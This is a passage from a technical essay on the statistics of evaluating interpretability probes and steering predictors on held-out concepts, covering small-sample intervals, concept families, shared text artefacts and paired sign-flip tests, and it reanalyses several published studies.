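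Billa then built 25 controlled concepts. Each has two possible answers, such as hot and cold, with about 22 items per answer and consistent prompt templates. The correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 mentioned earlier come from five models, using the 23 or 24 concepts for which steering could be measured. The difference from 0.18 is too large to plausibly be chance. The controlled result therefore applies to concepts built this way, and a benchmark that mixes toxicity, negation and academic tone resembles the first set more closely.

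About half of the controlled concepts have accessibility scores near zero and barely respond to steering. These concepts greatly raise the correlation, as the gap between two groups of concepts did in Lee and Kondor's study. A score that separated the top 12 of 24 concepts from the bottom 12, but ranked them at random within each half, would still have an expected rank correlation of 0.75. Such a score would help someone decide whether to try steering a concept, but not which of the more promising concepts to choose. Billa therefore also reports the correlation for concepts with an accessibility above 0.1.

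| Model | All controlled concepts | Accessibility above 0.1 | 95% interval for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.86 (23 concepts) | 0.93 (10 concepts) | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) | −0.08 to 0.84 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) | −0.25 to 0.87 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) | 0.59 to 0.96 |
| Llama-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) | 0.56 to 0.95 |

The intervals are approximate. Billa describes the correlation as moderate on smaller models and strong on larger ones, but the smallest model, Qwen-1.5B, has the highest correlation. With nine to 14 concepts per model, the differences could come from model size, model family or largely from chance.

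Billa doesn't report a leave-one-concept-out test, but the published values for Gemma-2-2B are enough to run one. A straight line that predicts each of the 24 concepts' steering effects from accessibility, fitted to the other 23 concepts, has a leave-one-out R² of 0.47. Its squared error is about half that of always predicting the mean of the other concepts. For the 12 concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, R² falls to 0.02 and the squared error is only 18% lower than that of predicting the mean. One concept, plant versus animal, accounts for about 40% of the remaining error. It has the second-highest accessibility, at 0.49, but a steering effect of only 0.04.

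The he/she concept also shows how much one value can change a correlation over 12 points. Billa's table gives its steering effect as 0.151, while the discussion cites it as a failure with an effect of 0.012, perhaps because the two figures are for different target words. Using the lower figure reduces the rank correlation among the 12 concepts from 0.52 to 0.15.

Billa advises against steering concepts whose accessibility stays below 0.05 and considers steering viable above 0.1. Billa set these thresholds on three models and checked them on two others. All five models used essentially the same concepts, so the check did not test the thresholds on new concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, eight concepts fall below 0.05, and none has a steering effect above 0.008. The rule was therefore right for all eight, which gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 69% on how often it would be right for other concepts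 of this kind.

The results from the five models are also far from independent. Accessibility in Gemma-2-2B predicts steering effects in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88, almost as well as those models' own scores do. Billa recommends using this to screen concepts on a small model to save compute. But it also means that a concept that fits the pattern by chance in one model will probably fit it in the other four.

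### Two measures that failed on nine concepts

With few concepts, researchers can also dismiss a predictor too quickly. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, in which a router at every layer sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They steered a model by pushing its router towards the experts that a concept's words usually go to, and measured how much more probable those words became than when they pushed it towards random experts.

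Athmaram and colleagues tested whether concepts with more distinctive or rarer words are easier to steer. Of the nine concepts, religion and money responded strongly. Religion words were about 20 times as probable as under random experts, and money words about six times as probable. Law responded weakly, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. Word distinctiveness and word rarity each had a correlation of 0.11 with steerability, and the researchers concluded that neither predicts it.

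A correlation of 0.11 over nine concepts has a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.72. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would observe 0.11 or less about one time in seven. Even if it were 0.7, the study would fail to find a significant correlation more than 40% of the time. The predictor is therefore unlikely to be nearly perfect, but it could still be quite useful. Henry also found a correlation of 0.11 between the size of 26 models and how often their concepts had several peaks. Henry called that result indeterminate because the interval extended to about 0.47.

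If the correlation uses the raw multiples and the unresponsive concepts are all near 1, religion alone accounts for about four fifths of the variation in steerability. The correlation then depends largely on religion's value on each measure.

The distinctiveness measure itself is also in some doubt. Athmaram and colleagues predicted in advance that religion and astronomy would score higher on it than two deliberately generic concepts, object and action, but religion and astronomy scored lower. A correlation near zero could therefore mean either that distinctive concepts are no easier to steer or that the measure doesn't capture distinctiveness.

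### A predictor tested on 30 new concepts

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tested a predictor of steering outcomes on held-out concepts. They generated 1.4 million steered responses from three models, covering 150 concepts such as "response with emojis" and "response in the persona of a lawyer". A language model labelled each response as under-steered, successful or over-steered. They used an ensemble of decision trees to predict the full response's label from how steering changed the activations during the first few tokens. This is an easier problem than Billa's, which is to judge a concept before any steering, because the start of a steered response is already available.

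They trained it on 120 concepts and held out 30. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. All figures are for difference-in-means steering.

| Features | Concepts | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | seen | 79.9 | 81.0 | 79.6 |
| All | unseen | 70.3 | 68.8 | 72.4 |
| Effect on activations | seen | 75.8 | 75.3 | 74.2 |
| Effect on activations | unseen | 72.4 | 71.5 | 72.2 |
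| Length of steering vector and strength | seen | 69.7 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| Length of steering vector and strength | unseen | 56.2 | 52.0 | 64.1 |

The last two rows suggest why it matters to hold out whole concepts. Each concept has one steering vector per model and method, and its length differs between concepts, so the length almost identifies the concept. A predictor can learn which strengths suit a vector of exactly that length, which helps with new prompts about the same concept but much less with a new concept. The features that describe how steering changes the activations lose only two to four points when whole concepts are held out.

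Testing only on seen concepts would have favoured the full set of features for all three models, but the activation features alone did better on unseen concepts for two of them. Fan and colleagues found a similar reversal with a simpler alternative, a linear probe on one layer and one token. At its best position, the probe was competitive on seen concepts but lost 9 to 13 points on unseen ones.

A drop of about 10 points is convincing with 30 held-out concepts. If F1 varied between concepts with a standard deviation of 13 points, similar to the spread in the nine-score example, the 95% margin for mean F1 would be about 5 points with 30 concepts and 10 with nine. The differences of two or three points between feature sets are less certain.

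The unseen concepts may also closely resemble concepts in the training set. Fan and colleagues split the list at random, and it contains closely related concepts, such as responses with emojis and responses with at least one emoji per sentence, or responses ending with "In conclusion" and responses ending with "In short". When one of a pair is held out, the other is usually in the training set. The scores on unseen concepts are therefore best read as performance on more concepts from a similar list.

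### How many blocks a ranking test had

Agarwal's benchmark compares 19 pooling strategies using Friedman's test, which ranks the strategies within each block of data and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Agarwal reports that the test used the 11 concepts that a linear probe handles adequately and gave p = 2.0×10⁻³⁶.

Eleven blocks cannot produce this value. With 11 concepts as blocks and 19 strategies, Friedman's statistic is at most 11 × (19 − 1) = 198, which it reaches when all the concepts rank the strategies identically. Even then, the usual chi-squared approximation would give a p value of about 2.5×10⁻³².

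The published average ranks show that the test actually used 33 blocks, one for each of 11 concepts in each of three models. To two decimal places, all 19 averages are whole numbers divided by 33, and those whole numbers add up to exactly the total that 33 rankings of 19 strategies must have. The test requires independent blocks, but the three models read the same passages, so their rankings for a concept are not independent.

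The next table shows what the published ranks imply for different numbers of blocks. The critical distance is the smallest difference between two strategies' average ranks that is significant in the Nemenyi follow-up test.

| Blocks | p for any difference | Critical distance | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (concepts) | 3×10⁻⁸ | 8.4 | 13 |
| 12.1 (Agarwal's "effective N") | 2×10⁻⁹ | 8.1 | 15 |
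| 33 (concepts in each model) | 2×10⁻³⁵ | 4.9 | about 76 |

Agarwal's reported critical distance of 8.069 matches the row with 12.1 blocks, but the 77 significant pairs match the row with 33. The reported p value is also close to the one in the 33-block row, and the treatment of ties may explain the remaining difference. Agarwal attributes the effective N of 12.106 to a correction for ties, but the formula for grouped data gives the same number for 33 blocks if the correlation between models is 0.86. That would be a sensible allowance for reusing the concepts. The critical distance planned before the study, 3.9, matches 51 blocks, or all 17 concepts in three models.

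With 11 blocks, the main conclusion that the pooling strategy matters still holds, but most of the significant pairwise differences are no longer significant. The main comparison is between hierarchical pooling, the best strategy, and the common practice of using the last token. Their average ranks differ by 8.42, which is above the critical distance for 12.1 blocks but just below the one for 11.

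The choice of 11 concepts causes another problem. According to Agarwal, pooling matters most for six concepts of medium difficulty, but the linearity check removed four of them. Of the 11 that remain, six are so easy that most strategies score above 0.90. Friedman's test gives a difference between 0.9998 and 0.9997 the same weight as one between 0.85 and 0.75.

Three other concepts (causation, hedging and contrast) have mean AUROCs of about 0.4. On these, a strategy that extracts no information scores 0.5 and beats most of the others. This probably explains why first-token pooling has a slightly better average rank than last-token pooling, even though its mean AUROC is lower (0.50 versus 0.76).

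Scores this far below 0.5 may come from how Agarwal built these concepts. The negatives are the positive passages rewritten to remove the marker words. If a passage is in the test fold and its near-identical counterpart is in the training data with the opposite label, the probe will tend to give the passage the wrong label.

### Concepts mistaken for extra models

The opposite mistake is possible when the question is about models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) asked whether larger models are easier to steer. They tested 24 concepts, such as cities, animals and abstractions, in five sizes of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A concept passed if steering along its direction made its own words more likely than a control concept's words, steering along the control's direction did the reverse, and steering along random directions did neither.

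The results depend on the steering layer and strength. When Wu, Zhao and Chen fixed both by hand, the pass rates from the smallest model to the largest were 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%. They then chose the layer and strength on three quarters of the concepts and scored the remaining quarter, repeating this until every concept had been held out. The pass rates rose to 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%.

Part of this improvement may come from having more concepts. The first set of rates is consistent with there being eight concepts. With eight, seven passes give a 95% interval of 47% to nearly 100%, and two passes give 3% to 65%. These intervals overlap, so even the best and worst of the five models are hard to tell apart.

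With the held-out choice of layer and strength, the steering effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Wu, Zhao and Chen call this test underpowered and point out that the five models are separate training runs. The interval is probably still too narrow for a claim about size in general, because they calculated it by resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models. If one of those models is unusually easy to steer for reasons unrelated to its size, this will affect the results for all 24 concepts, and adding more concepts will not correct it.

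A second analysis of the same five models used three test prompts per concept instead of six. It gave the same slope, 0.31, but its interval, from −2.87 to 4.05, was eight times as wide. Wu, Zhao and Chen attribute the wider interval to using fewer prompts. Halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by no more than about 41%, so most of the extra uncertainty must come from something else, possibly an unstable choice of layer and strength.

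## What success on held-out concepts says about new concepts

Suppose that a probe does well on all nine or twelve held-out concepts in a transfer test. Anyone who concludes that it will also do well on new concepts relies on three premises:

1. The tested concepts are a fair sample of the concepts on which people will use the probe.
2. Each held-out concept was as unfamiliar to the probe as a new one would be.
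3. The probe responds to the property that the label names, and not to some quirk of the benchmark's texts that other texts will lack.

The earlier calculations for nine and twelve concepts take all three for granted, and good held-out scores do not establish any of them.

### Concepts as a sample

Psychologists of language have run into the same sampling problem. Suppose researchers time 200 people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs to find out whether people read nouns faster. With enough people, they can be certain that these nouns are faster to read than these verbs. But any two lists of 20 words will differ a little in average reading time, so the result may not hold for nouns and verbs in general. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this kind of generalization the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", because the analysis treats the words as fixed, as if no others existed, while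 the conclusion is about the whole language.

Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that the usual tests could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. Probing benchmarks can easily be that extreme. Suppose a researcher compares six emotional concepts with six factual ones, and probes do equally well on both kinds. With the spreads from the nine-score example and 1,000 examples per concept, a test that treats all 12,000 examples as independent would find a significant difference about 84% of the time, instead of 5%.

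A recent dispute about language models raised the same issue. GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark made from 100 school mathematics problems, with 50 variants of each that change the names and numbers. The paper that introduced it tested 25 models, found lower accuracy on the variants than on the originals, and concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-evaluated 20 of the models, treating the 100 problems as a sample of possible problems, and found a significant change in accuracy for only eight.

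Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* extends Clark's argument to everything researchers want to generalise over, including stimuli, tasks and research sites. Psychologists routinely treat participants as a sample but seldom treat these other factors that way, which can greatly inflate false-positive rates. A probing study has the same problem if it calculates its interval over texts and then draws a conclusion about concepts.

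Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, replied that Yarkoni's approach cannot work because nobody can define the full set of ways to put a theoretical concept into practice. This objection has some force for probing too, because there is no list of all the properties a text can have, so "the mean score over all concepts" has no definite value. A researcher can avoid the problem by naming a narrower population, such as the 60 categories in a content policy, and sampling from that.

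Lakens and colleagues count falsification among the established ways of evaluating generality, and it doesn't require a population. If someone claims that a probe works on every concept of a certain kind, one clear failure refutes the claim, as the score of 0.52 does in the nine-score example. But a user can't tell from a refutation how often the probe will fail, and estimating that rate does require a population.

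Researchers can also overcorrect. In *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) complained that many psychologists ran one test over participants and another over words, then claimed full generality if both were significant, a practice Clark had never recommended. They also argued that the ordinary test over participants is correct when the experimenter has matched or counterbalanced the words. Comparing two probes on the same texts is a form of matching, and it removes differences in how hard the concepts are. But if each probe suits different concepts, the result still depends on which concepts are in the benchmark.

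Treating the concepts as fixed is legitimate when the claim is limited to them. If a company only needs to detect the nine kinds of content its policy bans, the narrow interval of 0.78 to 0.80 in the nine-score example is the right one. But limiting the claim this way removes most of the reason for holding concepts out. A company with labelled examples of all nine kinds should train on all of them, so the held-out scores describe probes it would never use. The scores are still useful for studying whether the model represents these nine concepts similarly enough for a probe to transfer between them.

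### Related concepts

Even a fair sample can mislead if its concepts come in families. Take twelve topics of true and false statements, in four families of three:

- geography: cities, rivers and mountains
- living things: mammals, birds and plants
- arithmetic: sums, products and comparisons
- history: battles, rulers and treaties

When a researcher holds out cities, rivers and mountains stay in the training set.

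A simple model shows how much this can matter. In each topic, the average activations of true and false statements differ by some vector δ. Let δ have three perpendicular parts: one that all twelve topics share, of length a; one that only the topic's family shares, of length b; and one that belongs to the topic alone, of length 1. Individual statements scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe's direction w is the average of δ over the training topics. With plenty of training examples, its AUROC on a held-out topic is

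Φ( w·δ / (√2 |w|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

When one topic is held out, 2 of the 11 training topics are its relatives, so w·δ = a² + (2/11)b². Holding out the whole family leaves 9 training topics, none of them relatives, so w·δ is only a². The last two columns of the table show how a final probe, trained on all 12 topics, would perform on a new topic.

| Shared part (a) | Family part (b) | One topic held out | Whole family held out | New topic, known family | New topic, new family |
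|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In the top row, the four families have nothing in common. Leave-one-concept-out still gives an AUROC of 0.77 on each of the twelve topics, although the probe would be useless on a fifth family. Holding out whole families reveals this failure.

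In the bottom row, which has no families, holding out three topics instead of one makes almost no difference. In a real benchmark, the smaller training set might lower the scores somewhat. A researcher can check this by also holding out three topics from three different families, which removes just as much data but leaves other topics from each family in the training set.

Lee and Kondor's safety concepts somewhat resemble the top row, because most are closely related to others in the set, and sentiment, which is not closely related to any, scored near chance.

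Holding out families reduces statistical precision. Suppose twelve scores have a standard deviation of 0.13, and half of their variance lies between the four families. The twelve scores then estimate the mean only as precisely as six independent scores would. A 95% interval calculated from the four family averages has a margin of error of about 0.17, compared with 0.08 for an interval that ignores the families. By the rank argument, a fifth family has a one in five chance of scoring below all four.

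The boundaries between families are also a matter of judgement. Statements that compare the populations of two cities could count as geography or as arithmetic. Researchers who draw the boundaries after seeing the scores can make the gap between the two tests look larger or smaller.

### Artefacts that every concept shares

In the model above, the part that all twelve topics share could be something other than truth. If one template made the true statements slightly longer in every topic, length would also produce a shared difference. With a = 2 and b = 0, the AUROC would still be 0.92 for every held-out topic and every held-out family. Leave-one-concept-out can't detect this cue because it is in both the training and test texts of every fold.

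One way to look for shared cues is to run the same transfer test on the text alone. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) did this by training classifiers on counts of short letter and word sequences, without a language model. A probe that doesn't beat these classifiers' accuracy gives no evidence that the model computes anything beyond the wording. Garg used the true-false datasets of Marks and Tegmark (2023), who reported that a truth probe trained on one dataset often works on another. The table gives accuracies for probes on two sizes of Llama-2, with chance at 0.50.

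| Training data | Test data | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The top two rows are strong evidence for the probes. Text classifiers reached 0.99 and 0.97 within the two number datasets, so the wording of those datasets contains cues. But those cues did not help them judge translations, while the probes were almost always right on the translations.

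In the bottom row, the cue reverses. A large first number makes "x is larger than y" likely to be true and "x is smaller than y" likely to be false. The text classifier got every statement wrong, and the smaller model's probe got 93% wrong, so it may have learned much the same cue. The negated city statements are the original city statements with "not" inserted and the labels flipped, so a classifier that has memorised which cities go with which countries will tend to get them wrong. A reversed cue may also explain the AUROC of 0.20 for Gangloff's word-count baseline.

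A text-only score near chance rules out only the cues that these classifiers can learn. For example, a language model may assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones because the true ones appeared more often in its training data. A classifier trained on a few hundred statements could not learn that difference, but a probe could detect it instead of truth.

When one language model writes all the texts, its style can become a cue. Garg examined published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations in which GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-Chat played the user. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but classifiers given only the text reached 92% to 98%. For the three attributes with data from both generators, Garg also trained text classifiers on one generator's conversations and tested them on the other's.

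| Attribute | Trained and tested on GPT-3.5 | Trained on GPT-3.5, tested on Llama-2-Chat | Trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gender | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Scores drop from the first column to the second, and Garg attributes part of this drop to the generator's style. The last column suggests that this is true for age and socioeconomic status, where training on the other generator's conversations lowers the score by five and seven points, respectively. For gender it lowers the score by only one point, so nearly all of the drop comes from gender being harder to read in Llama-2-Chat's conversations.

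Holding out groups removes a cue only if the groups do not share it. Garg also examines probes that predict dates and locations from names. For films, songs and books, the published split held out entire creators, and the spelling of the titles explained only 16% of the variance in release dates. For places in New York City, the split held out whole complexes of buildings, but spelling still explained 33% of the variance in location. Garg suggests this is because borough names and numbers recur across complexes. The published probes explained 22% of the variance in release dates and 36% in location, so they had no clear advantage over spelling.

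The variants in GSM-Symbolic also shared an artefact. Their numbers tended to be larger than those in the original problems, and adjusting for this removed the statistical significance in four of the eight remaining cases. Generating more variants with the same procedure would not have exposed the problem.

### Whether held-out groups make scores too low

Ecologists have long disputed whether holding out groups is too harsh a test. They measure something, such as the amount of wood in a forest, at a limited number of places and train a model to predict it everywhere else on a map. Random cross-validation tests the model on points that may be right next to training points, while spatial cross-validation holds out whole regions. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023) cites a finding that random cross-validation can be up to 40% more optimistic.

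Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) review the dispute over random cross-validation in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*. Ploton and colleagues (2020) found that the R² of a forest biomass model in central Africa ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, depending on the evaluation method. They argued that random cross-validation gives overly optimistic results because nearby places resemble each other.

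Wadoux and colleagues (2021) replied in "Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy". If the sampled places are spread randomly over the map, most other places are close to a sample. Holding out whole regions then tests a harder task than predicting the rest of the map, and in their simulations it severely overestimated the error. They recommended testing on a random sample of places from the mapped area. But they also found that random cross-validation greatly overestimates accuracy when the samples are clustered, so the two sides disagree less about the facts than a reader might expect from the title.

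A more recent approach makes the test as hard as the intended use. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes a leave-one-out method that does this by matching distances. It measures how far the places on the map are from their nearest sample, then chooses the training points in each fold so that the test points are about as far from their nearest training point.

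Linnenbrink and colleagues tested a version of this method on simulated maps of biomass in the Amazon, with four sampling designs and 100 repetitions. Matching the distances gave reliable estimates for random, biased and clustered samples. When the map covered a region with no samples, even the matched and spatial methods overestimated the model's accuracy, because the new region had conditions that were missing from the training data.

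The same reasoning applies to families of concepts. In the second row of the family table, the leave-one-concept-out score of 0.84 underestimates performance on a new topic from a known family (0.90) and far overestimates it on one from a new family (0.65). If 40% of future topics come from known families, the probe's average AUROC on future topics will be 0.75. Weighting the two held-out scores in the same proportions gives 0.72 (0.4 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.64), which is closer than either score alone.

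Matching is harder with concepts than with maps. A map shows every place where the ecologist will use the model, but future concepts are usually unknown. Researchers also lack a proven measure of distance between concepts. Lee and Kondor's in-span fraction is one candidate, but it was almost uncorrelated with AUROC across their concepts.

Linnenbrink and colleagues also recommend limiting claims to the "area of applicability", meaning places whose conditions are no more unusual than those in cross-validation. Checking this needs no labels, so before using a probe on a new concept, a researcher could similarly compare the activations of the new texts with those in the benchmark. This would detect unfamiliar texts, but not a concept whose texts look familiar and on which the probe fails for some other reason.

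### How many training concepts it takes to rule out a false cue

Researchers in domain generalisation study how to train a model on several sources of data, called environments, so that it works on a new one. In a transfer test, each training concept is an environment. Invariant risk minimisation trains a model to use features whose best weight is the same in every environment, in the hope that this will exclude misleading cues.

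*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced the method, proves that it works for linear models if the number of environments grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the learned representation. The paper calls this result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in its experiments.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld and colleagues derived a sharper threshold for a simple linear model. Suppose that misleading cues occupy d directions in the activations. Along these directions, the positives of concept k are centred at m_k and its negatives at −m_k, with variance v_k around each. If a probe uses a single combination p of these directions, the best weight for it is proportional to

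(p·m_k) / v_k.

The method cannot distinguish the cue p from a genuine feature if this ratio is the same for every training concept. This condition gives one equation per concept, in d unknowns. If there are no more concepts than misleading directions, the equations generally have a solution. The method then uses p, because p lowers the training error below what the genuine features can achieve alone. If there are more concepts than directions, the equations generally have no solution, and the method discards the misleading cues.

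This guarantee covers at most seven misleading directions when each fold has eight training concepts, and at most ten when each has eleven. Nobody knows how many misleading directions there are among thousands of activations. Ordinary probes have no such guarantee, because fitting a logistic regression doesn't involve testing whether a feature's best weight is the same across concepts.

However, the theorem is about what training can rule out, and holding out a concept adds a test. A combination that happens to fit eight concepts will usually fail on a ninth, unless the ninth is related to the others or shares an artefact with them. Good held-out scores are therefore evidence against such a coincidence. As with choosing layers, this evidence is weaker if the researcher keeps the best of many probes.

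The choice of training concepts can matter more than their number. In Marks and Tegmark's data, a probe trained only on cities was 37% accurate on negated cities in the larger model. A probe trained on both datasets, which reverse any link between a city and a label, was 99% accurate on negated translations. The test sets differ, so the two accuracies aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that one pair of datasets with opposite cues can help more than several similar datasets.

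### Which claims the test supports

The table assumes a transfer test with nine to twelve concepts, no leaks between folds, and good scores on every held-out concept.

| Claim | Support | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| A probe trained on the other concepts works on each concept in this benchmark | Supported | Needs only enough test texts per concept |
| A probe can use features that these concepts have in common | Supported | The features may be artefacts, or only families may share them |
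| The probe works on most concepts from the same source | Weakly supported | The lower bound is 72% for nine concepts and 78% for twelve, if they are a fair sample |
| The next concept from the same source will score above the worst one so far | Weakly supported | The probability is about 90% for nine concepts and 92% for twelve, if the concepts are exchangeable |
| The probe works on unrelated families of concepts | Not supported | Requires holding out whole families, and three or four families give only weak evidence |
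| The probe detects the property itself, not wording or a generator's style | Not supported | Requires a text-only baseline on the same folds and texts from other sources |
| The probe uses no cue that will fail on a new concept | Not supported | Eight or 11 training concepts can rule out only a few misleading directions |
| The probe works on every concept | Not supported | No number of successes proves this, and one clear failure refutes it |

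## Analysing results with the concept as the unit

An analysis that supports a claim about concepts in general should count each concept once. The researcher reduces the test texts to one held-out score per concept and treats those K scores as the data. The methods below differ in what they assume about the scores and in how they behave when there are only nine to twelve. They keep a researcher from claiming more than the tested concepts can support, but they add no information about concepts outside the benchmark.

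### One score per concept

The simplest analysis has three steps:

1. Compute one held-out score for each concept.
2. Report all K scores, with the number of concepts next to the number of texts.
3. Calculate the t interval for their mean, with K−1 degrees of freedom.

For the nine-score example, the report would read "mean 0.79, 95% interval 0.69 to 0.89, 9 concepts, 9,000 texts", followed by the individual scores, from 0.93 down to 0.52. Miller recommends giving both counts whenever questions come in groups. The list is at least as useful as the interval, because only the list shows that the probe nearly failed on one concept.

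Having many texts per concept does not justify the t interval's assumption of roughly normal scores. One argument for this kind of interval is that when groups are large, each group's estimate is close to normal because it averages many observations. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) point out in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, that this argument fails when all the observations in a group share a common effect. In a probing benchmark, the shared effect is the concept's difficulty, which accounts for 99% of the variance in the example.

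The interval can therefore be badly wrong if a probe fails on a small share of concepts. Suppose a probe scores between 0.83 and 0.87 on nine tenths of all concepts and 0.50 on the rest, for a mean of about 0.815. A random set of nine concepts includes none of the low-scoring ones 39% of the time, and a set of twelve 28%. The interval is then very narrow, centred near 0.85, and excludes the true mean.

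A milder problem is that AUROC cannot exceed 1, yet the 95% prediction interval for a tenth concept runs from 0.47 to 1.11. Running step 3 on the logits of the scores, ln(y/(1−y)), and converting back gives a prediction interval of 0.40 to 0.97. The interval for the typical concept is then 0.71 to 0.89.

Some statisticians would not calculate an interval from so few scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points. Arawjo based this cut-off loosely on simulations in which controlling false positives without losing power was hardest at about that size.

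### The percentile bootstrap

A percentile bootstrap over concepts draws nine concepts from the nine with replacement, averages their scores, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages. It looks safer than a t interval because it doesn't assume normality, but it is too narrow for the same two reasons as the clustered interval described earlier: a smaller standard error and a multiplier of about 1.96. For roughly normal scores, its width relative to the t interval is

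1.96 × √((K−1)/K) / t,

which is 0.80 for nine concepts and 0.85 for twelve. It is therefore about 20% or 15% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only about 90% or 91% of the time. For the nine scores, the bootstrap interval is roughly 0.71 to 0.87.

Coverage can be worse on real benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, varying the number of templates they came from. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the model's score on the full set of problems.

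| Templates | Problems per template | Treating problems as independent | Bootstrap over templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 51% | 85% |

The bootstrap's 85% is lower than the 90% expected in theory for ten groups, probably because Qiu's ten templates came from three difficulty levels, with only three or four templates to resample in each.

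Qiu also used 15 other questions to estimate ρ, the correlation between results on problems from the same template. The ordinary standard error is then multiplied by √(1 + (V−1)ρ), where V is the number of problems per template. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% when several problems shared a template. It worked less well for a score that gives the model 16 attempts at each problem, where coverage with ten templates was 76%.

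A probing study could borrow ρ in the same way from an earlier benchmark with many more concepts, assuming that the earlier probe varied as much from concept to concept as the new one does. In Qiu's second dataset, which contains software tasks from 12 code repositories, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most of the AI systems, even though they all attempted the same tasks.

### Comparing two probes by flipping signs

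Suppose that a researcher tests a second probe on the same nine concepts, with these invented results:

| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First probe | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Second probe | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Difference | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.09 |

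The mean difference is 0.038. Treating the two rows as separate samples gives an interval of −0.08 to 0.16, which is too wide to tell the probes apart. A t interval for the nine differences is narrower, from 0.009 to 0.066, because subtracting removes the difficulty that both probes share. Miller recommends such paired comparisons for language models and gives a clustered formula for them. With nine concepts of equal size, that formula makes the interval a fifth too narrow, for the same reasons as before.

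The exact sign-flip test avoids the t distribution. If the two probes are equally good on every concept, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, which suggests this procedure:

1. Compute the difference d_k for each concept and the mean of the differences.
2. Keep the sizes of the differences but try every possible combination of signs. There are 2^K combinations, which is 512 for nine concepts and 4,096 for twelve.
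3. Count the combinations whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Their share is the two-sided p value.

In the example, the only negative difference is 0.03. A combination of signs gives a mean at least as high as the observed one only if the sizes of its negative differences add up to 0.03 or less. Seven combinations qualify: no negatives, 0.01 alone, either 0.02 alone, 0.03 alone, and 0.01 with either 0.02. Another seven give means at least as far below zero, so p is 14/512, or 2.7%. The smallest possible p-value is 2/512 (0.4%) for nine concepts and 2/4,096 (0.05%) for twelve.

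The test is exact under the hypothesis that the differences are independent and symmetric around zero, which is stronger than the hypothesis that they average zero. Suppose the second probe gains 0.02 on 90% of all concepts and loses 0.18 on the other 10%, so the average difference is zero. Nine random concepts will all show gains 39% of the time, and the test will then give its smallest possible p value. Leave-one-concept-out differences are also somewhat dependent because they share training concepts, so the test is only approximate for them.

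If the concepts come in families, all the concepts in a family have to change sign together. With four families there are only 16 sign combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p value is 12.5% and no result can be significant at the 5% level.

### Exact tests for rank correlations

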